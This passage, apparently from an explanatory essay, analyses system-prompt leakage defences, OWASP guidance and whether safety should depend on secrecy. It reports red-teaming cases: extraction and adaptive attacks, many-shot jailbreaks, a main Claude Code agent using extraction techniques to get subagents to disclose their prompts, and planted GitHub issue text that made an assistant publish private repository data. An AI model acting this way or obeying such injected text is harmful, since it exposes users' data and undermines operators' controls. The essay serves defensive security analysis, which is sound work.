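The attention term is low when the first token of the reply attends more to the secrecy instruction than to the user's message. The refusal term is low when the model answers extraction requests with the fixed sentence. The usefulness term is low when the model's answers to harmless questions stay close to the ones it gives without the defence. The λ weights set how much each term counts. Training used 200 harmless questions and 20 extraction requests, and took about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end processor.

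AREA reduced leakage much more than the secrecy instruction alone and lowered usefulness by 0.4 to 0.8 points. This shows that the learned vectors help, but it is weaker evidence that attention drift causes leaks, because the researchers also trained the vectors directly to make the model refuse. On larger Qwen and Llama models, with up to 72 billion parameters, AREA also had the best balance between secrecy and usefulness, as measured by a combined score that Yang and colleagues designed.

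The defender needs access to the model's parameters to train AREA's vectors, though the training doesn't change those parameters. Yang and colleagues assume that the platform operator has this access. A pharmacy that rents a closed model and can only send it text couldn't train AREA itself. The software for the researchers' three working agents didn't accept vectors, so they converted the learned vectors into ordinary tokens. A platform could therefore, in principle, train the defence and deploy it as text.

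Yang and colleagues also tested AREA against attackers who knew how it worked. Requests designed to compete with the secrecy instruction for attention, or to distract the model with a long harmless passage, had leakage scores of 1.17 and 1.22, compared with 7.54 and 6.93 on an undefended model. AREA did worse in the test mentioned earlier, in which the attacker could compare the replies with the true prompt and keep the closest ones, which were mostly paraphrases. A real attacker couldn't make that comparison. Giving usefulness less weight in training restored some of the protection.

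### From less leakage to fewer jailbreaks

These experiments measure how much of a prompt attackers recover or how many extraction attempts a detector catches. None of them tests whether the defences make later jailbreaks less successful, so a lower leakage score is not evidence of fewer jailbreaks.

A defence could prevent most leaks and still leave the product no safer if it also makes the model follow its safety rules less well. In the earlier example, jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time without the prompt and 25% with it, so an 80% recovery rate gave an overall success rate of 22.4%. Lowering the recovery rate to 10% would reduce overall success to 13.3%. But if the defence also raised the jailbreak success rates to 22% without the prompt and 35% with it, overall success would be 23.3%, slightly higher than the original 22.4%.

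Some of these defences could plausibly weaken the safeguards they hide. Learned vectors that fail to reproduce the pharmacy's rule on doses would weaken the rule as well as hide it. PromptKeeper's dummy prompt doesn't contain the pharmacy's rules, so after a suspected leak, the customer gets a reply generated without the instruction to limit advice on doses. Neither risk affects safeguards enforced outside the model.

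Some evidence also suggests that a leak can accompany successful protection. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) tests defences against many-shot jailbreaks, which use a long series of examples to lead the model into forbidden behaviour. The most effective defence was adding the system prompt after the examples. But models often repeated the system prompt before answering, and the researchers suggest that this reminded the model of its goal. They illustrate this with a single example from Gemma-3-27B and leave the question for further work. If they are right, filtering out the repeated text after the model has finished might do no harm, but training the model not to repeat it could weaken the protection.

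To test whether hiding the prompt improves safety, evaluators would have to run the same jailbreaks with the leakage defence on and off, and give the prompt to some attackers in each condition. If the defence reduced jailbreaks even among attackers who already had the prompt, secrecy could not explain the whole improvement. AdvGuard, for example, might stop a jailbreak by ending a suspicious session.

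## Whether safety should depend on secrecy

A developer who expects the system prompt to leak can design the product so that a leak does little harm. OWASP recommends this in its 2025 entry on system-prompt leakage and advises against treating the prompt as a secret or a security control. This is good advice for anything that ordinary software can check, but it is less helpful for rules that only the model can apply, where a little secrecy may still be worthwhile.

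### OWASP's argument

OWASP expects attackers to discover hidden instructions, and notes that even those who never see the wording can work out many of the rules by using the product. A prompt injection can also make a model disobey its instructions whether or not anyone has read them. OWASP therefore concludes that "disclosure of the system prompt itself does not present the real risk". If a leak leads to harm, the fault lies in what the developer put in the prompt or left the model to enforce.

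It is sensible to design a system as if its prompt will be disclosed, even when the model resists extraction well, because a developer usually can't tell whether someone has obtained the prompt and can't take it back afterwards. Zheng and colleagues go further and write that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology". That is too strong, since 50 models did not reveal their planted code in the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues.

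The point about inference is weaker for exceptions that customers would not think to ask about. The argument rests mostly on the unreliability of prompt rules. If a persuasive user can talk the model out of a rule without having seen it, hiding the rule won't make it reliable. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list a 2023 incident at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership, where a customer told the sales chatbot to agree with everything he said. The chatbot then accepted one dollar for a new Tahoe and called this a legally binding offer. Keeping the prompt secret would not have helped the dealership, because the customer did not need to see it.

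These premises show that developers shouldn't rely on secrecy, but not that a leak is harmless. One of OWASP's own two attack scenarios suggests that it isn't. In that scenario, a system prompt forbids offensive content, external links and code execution. An attacker extracts the prompt, then uses a prompt injection to get past these rules and run code on the system. OWASP could fairly reply that the real fault was letting the model decide whether to run a stranger's code, but the attacker may have learned from the prompt that the system could run code.

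### The 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list on 3 August 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from the web-security company Invicti, the entry is now called Hidden Context Exposure and has moved from seventh place to eighth. It covers everything the application puts in the model's context that the user can't see, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents.

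OWASP also changed how it ranks risks. A practitioner vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and the rest comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Incident counts are a poor guide to how much a leak helps an attacker. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to better defences, but it is probably also because people who trick a chatbot seldom file a vulnerability report.

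The 2026 entry describes exposure as an amplifier of other risks. If we take this literally, disclosure multiplies the attack success rate by some factor *k*, and the gain from disclosure is

(*k* − 1) × *s*₀,

where *s*₀ is the success rate without the prompt. In the invented experiment described earlier, the rate rose from 12% to 25%, so *k* was about 2.1. Suppose the developer then adds safeguards outside the model that cut *s*₀ to 1%. With the same factor, an attacker who has the prompt succeeds 2.1% of the time, and the gain falls from 13 points to 1.1. On this view, any safeguard that works without secrecy also makes secrecy less valuable.

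However, the factor may vary. An attack that requires a tool's exact name might almost never work without the tool description but often work with it. Multiplication is a poor model of such cases because the leak supplies information the attack needs.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change, has to stay secret. Security engineers have since extended this idea to other systems as a warning against "security by obscurity". Invicti links OWASP's new guidance to that warning.

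The principle works for ciphers because a key is hard to guess and can be replaced. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, so someone who knows exactly how a good cipher works still has to find the right one. If the key leaks, the users choose another and the cipher is as strong as before.

A rule in a system prompt has no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which can be replaced if it leaks. Anyone could guess that a pharmacy chatbot limits its advice on doses. If the exact rule leaks, the pharmacy can reword it, but the new version must forbid the same thing, so a way round the old rule will probably work on the new one too. To regain the protection it had before the leak, the pharmacy would have to change what the chatbot is supposed to do.

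Passwords and access keys are replaceable, but they don't belong in a prompt. A developer can make a few other parts of the prompt replaceable. For instance, an application can put new random markers around retrieved documents in every conversation, so that an attacker can't forge them from an old copy of the prompt. This protects the product only if the model respects the markers. The gibberish prefix that Mo and colleagues trained is also replaceable, although it kept most of its protection after disclosure.

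Kerckhoffs's principle rules out depending on a secret design, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the design. For example, the US National Security Agency has kept some of its ciphers classified. A developer can likewise build a product that stays safe if its system prompt leaks, and still keep the prompt private.

### What secrecy is worth

The argument for keeping system prompts private is that it makes an attacker work harder and requires little of the developer. Zheng and colleagues describe extraction as the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security-training company SecureFlag, gives the example of an attacker who extracts only tool descriptions. The descriptions contain no password and the attacker has not yet broken any rule, but the tool names and parameters provide targets for later injections. Neither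 source measures how much the extracted information helps an attacker, though the experiments with an airline's policy and Uber's filter give the argument some support.

Secrecy prevents harm only when the attacker fails to recover the prompt. Compared with publishing the prompt, keeping it private therefore lowers the attacker's success rate by an average of

(1 − *r*) × (*s*₁ − *s*₀),

where *r* is the probability of recovery and *s*₁ is the success rate with the prompt. If recovery works 80% of the time and disclosure adds 13 points, secrecy is worth 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 points. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these invented cases show:

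| Assumption | Attack success if the prompt is public | If the developer keeps it private | Value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers recover an accurate prompt 80% of the time | 25% | 22.4% | 2.6 points |
| Attackers recover an accurate prompt 10% of the time | 25% | 13.3% | 11.7 points |
| Attackers recover a flawed version 80% of the time | 25% | 18.4% | 6.6 points |
| Each attacker has a 10% chance, but 20 have already tried and would have posted the prompt online | 25% | 23.4% | 1.6 points |
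| Recovery works 80% of the time, but outside safeguards cut success without the prompt to 1% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.2 points |

In the row with flawed recoveries, attackers succeed 20% of the time with the text they extract. Publication would give them the exact text, so secrecy protects more than the simple calculation suggests. It protects less if attackers share what they extract. If 20 people each have an independent 10% chance of recovering the prompt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. The popular GitHub collections of leaked prompts make this a realistic concern. Secrecy gives no protection to an agent whose prompt anyone can read in the installed program.

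A patient attacker will probably succeed with or without the system prompt, but keeping it secret makes the attack take longer. An attacker needs about eight attempts on average without the prompt, at a 12% success rate, and about four with it, at 25%. The extra attempts give an operator who is watching more chances to notice. SecureFlag recommends logging and rate limits partly to gain this time.

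Keeping a prompt private takes almost no effort, but actively defending it may not be worthwhile. By the same arithmetic, a secrecy instruction that lowered prompt recovery from 80% to 75% would lower attack success by 0.65 points. That may justify one extra line in the prompt, but hardly a defence that makes ordinary answers noticeably worse. The greatest danger may be false confidence, since a developer who trusts the hidden prompt and leaves out a permission check could easily raise attack success by far more than 2.6 points.

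### Designs that survive disclosure

OWASP wants critical controls to run in ordinary software, where they behave predictably and someone can audit them. These controls work the same way whether or not the attacker has read the prompt, though none of them protects everything.

Authorisation is the clearest case. SecureFlag describes a support chatbot whose prompt sends customers with a certain tier label to a premium agent and everyone else to a standard one. An attacker who reads the prompt can claim to have the label. If the application takes the tier from the customer's account before the model receives the message, knowing the label does not help the attacker.

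Permission checks don't stop an attacker who misuses access that the user legitimately has. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list a 2025 case in which a developer asked an AI assistant to check the open issues (problem reports) on GitHub. Text planted in one issue made the assistant publish data from the developer's private repositories. Checking the developer's account would not have prevented the theft, because the developer was entitled to read that data. Giving the assistant narrower permissions for the task, or requiring approval before it published anything, might have prevented it.

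Independent filters can catch a forbidden reply however the attacker phrased the request. OWASP prefers them to prompt instructions, and notes that even training does not guarantee that a model will behave as intended. But attackers can find a filter's gaps by trial and error. In 2024, according to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, members of a Telegram group got round the filters of Microsoft Designer, an image generator, and mass-produced fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift. One post drew 45 million views, and Microsoft later closed the loophole. Nothing in the researchers' account suggests that the group had a leaked system prompt.

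Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends splitting them among several agents. SecureFlag adds that the model should see only the tools and parameters it needs, and that their descriptions should not hint at roles or authorisation. This limits both what a leak reveals and what an attacker can do.

The instructions for Claude Code's file-exploring agent forbid changing files. This amounts to least privilege only if the software also withholds the tools for changing them; otherwise, it is just another rule in the prompt.

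Agents with separate permissions can also influence one another. When Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code for its subagents' prompts, the subagents at first refused. The researchers then told the main agent to use extraction techniques, and it got the subagents to disclose their prompts. This attack only disclosed prompts, but hostile text could perhaps pass the same way from an agent that reads web pages to one that can change files. The agent that can change files would need its own checks on requests, even those from within the same product.

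If software enforces a coding agent's list of approved commands, an attacker who has read the list can choose from the permitted commands but can't add to them. A permitted command can still do harm, though. For example, a command that runs a project's tests also runs whatever code someone has put in those tests. A shorter list is safer, but the user has to approve more commands by hand, and users who get tired of this may turn the protection off.

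Keeping credentials out of the prompt prevents an attacker from copying a key and using it elsewhere. But the tool still needs the key, and an attacker may get the chatbot to call the tool. The developer therefore also needs spending limits and checks on what the tool returns to each user.

OWASP advises developers to avoid controlling behaviour through the prompt "where possible", but for many rules, such as the pharmacy's limit on doses, there is no complete alternative. The pharmacy can still reduce what an attacker would gain from reading the rule. If it moved the exception for pharmacists to a separate chatbot behind a login, the public chatbot's prompt would contain no exception to exploit. This should help if, as conjectured earlier, disclosure matters most for conditions the model can't verify.

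### Developers that publish their prompts

Some companies now publish at least part of their instructions. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company wanted the public to be able to review later changes. The published text contains a policy section, a principle of "maximal truthfulness" and product information, such as subscription details.

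Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, but these don't apply to products that other developers build on its models. Outsiders can also read the prompts of several coding agents, as described earlier.

A company can publish its system prompt and still keep its external filters and the details of its safety training private. The public can't be certain that the published text is the one in use. Zheng and colleagues extracted text that closely matches the prompt xAI published, which is reassuring, but a similarity score can't rule out a missing sentence. Publication does at least give outsiders a text to compare with a supposed leak, which they lacked when DeepSeek dismissed one as a hallucination.

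Neither company appears to have reported whether publication made its models easier to jailbreak. By the earlier formula, publication adds little risk if nearly everyone who wants the prompt can already get it. Zheng and colleagues found that Grok described its instructions in detail without resistance, which they regard as a deliberate choice rather than a vulnerability. The added risk could be greater for a developer whose prompt contains unusual exceptions and whose model rarely leaks it.

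To test whether publishing system prompts makes assistants easier to jailbreak, a platform that hosts thousands of them could publish the prompts of a randomly chosen half, with the developers' consent. It would have to assign testers to both halves, because attackers who chose their own targets might choose the assistants whose prompts they could read. Comparing jailbreak rates before and after publication would be a weak test, because companies also change their models and filters. Comparing companies that publish with companies that don't would be no better, since those that publish probably have less worth hiding.

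### How vendors rate a leak

Vendors disagree on whether a leaked prompt is a security vulnerability. Yang and colleagues reported their findings to the six platforms they studied, and all six acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave the researchers some recognition under their bug bounty programmes. OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance and Tencent assigned no formal severity. The study included no platform run by Google or Microsoft.

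Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that the company can fix directly. The policy concerns model safety in general, and its reasoning applies only partly to leaked prompts. No single patch will stop a model from reciting its instructions, but a developer can cancel an exposed API key the same day. The flaw in Open WebUI was also an ordinary bug, and its developers fixed it in a new version.

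The 2026 OWASP entry has no fixed severity rating for exposed context. In SecureFlag's summary, severity ranges from informational, if the context contains no secrets or security-relevant logic, to critical, if it contains credentials or if authorisation depends on keeping it hidden.

On this scale, the leaks that Yang and colleagues found would get very different ratings. The roughly 17 applications that disclosed access secrets could rate near the top. Most of the others disclosed only task descriptions and operating rules. The severity of those leaks depends on what else enforces the rules, which can't be determined from the prompt alone. Leaking the pharmacy's instruction to look up orders only for the logged-in customer would be close to informational if the database checks the login, and critical if the instruction is the only safeguard.
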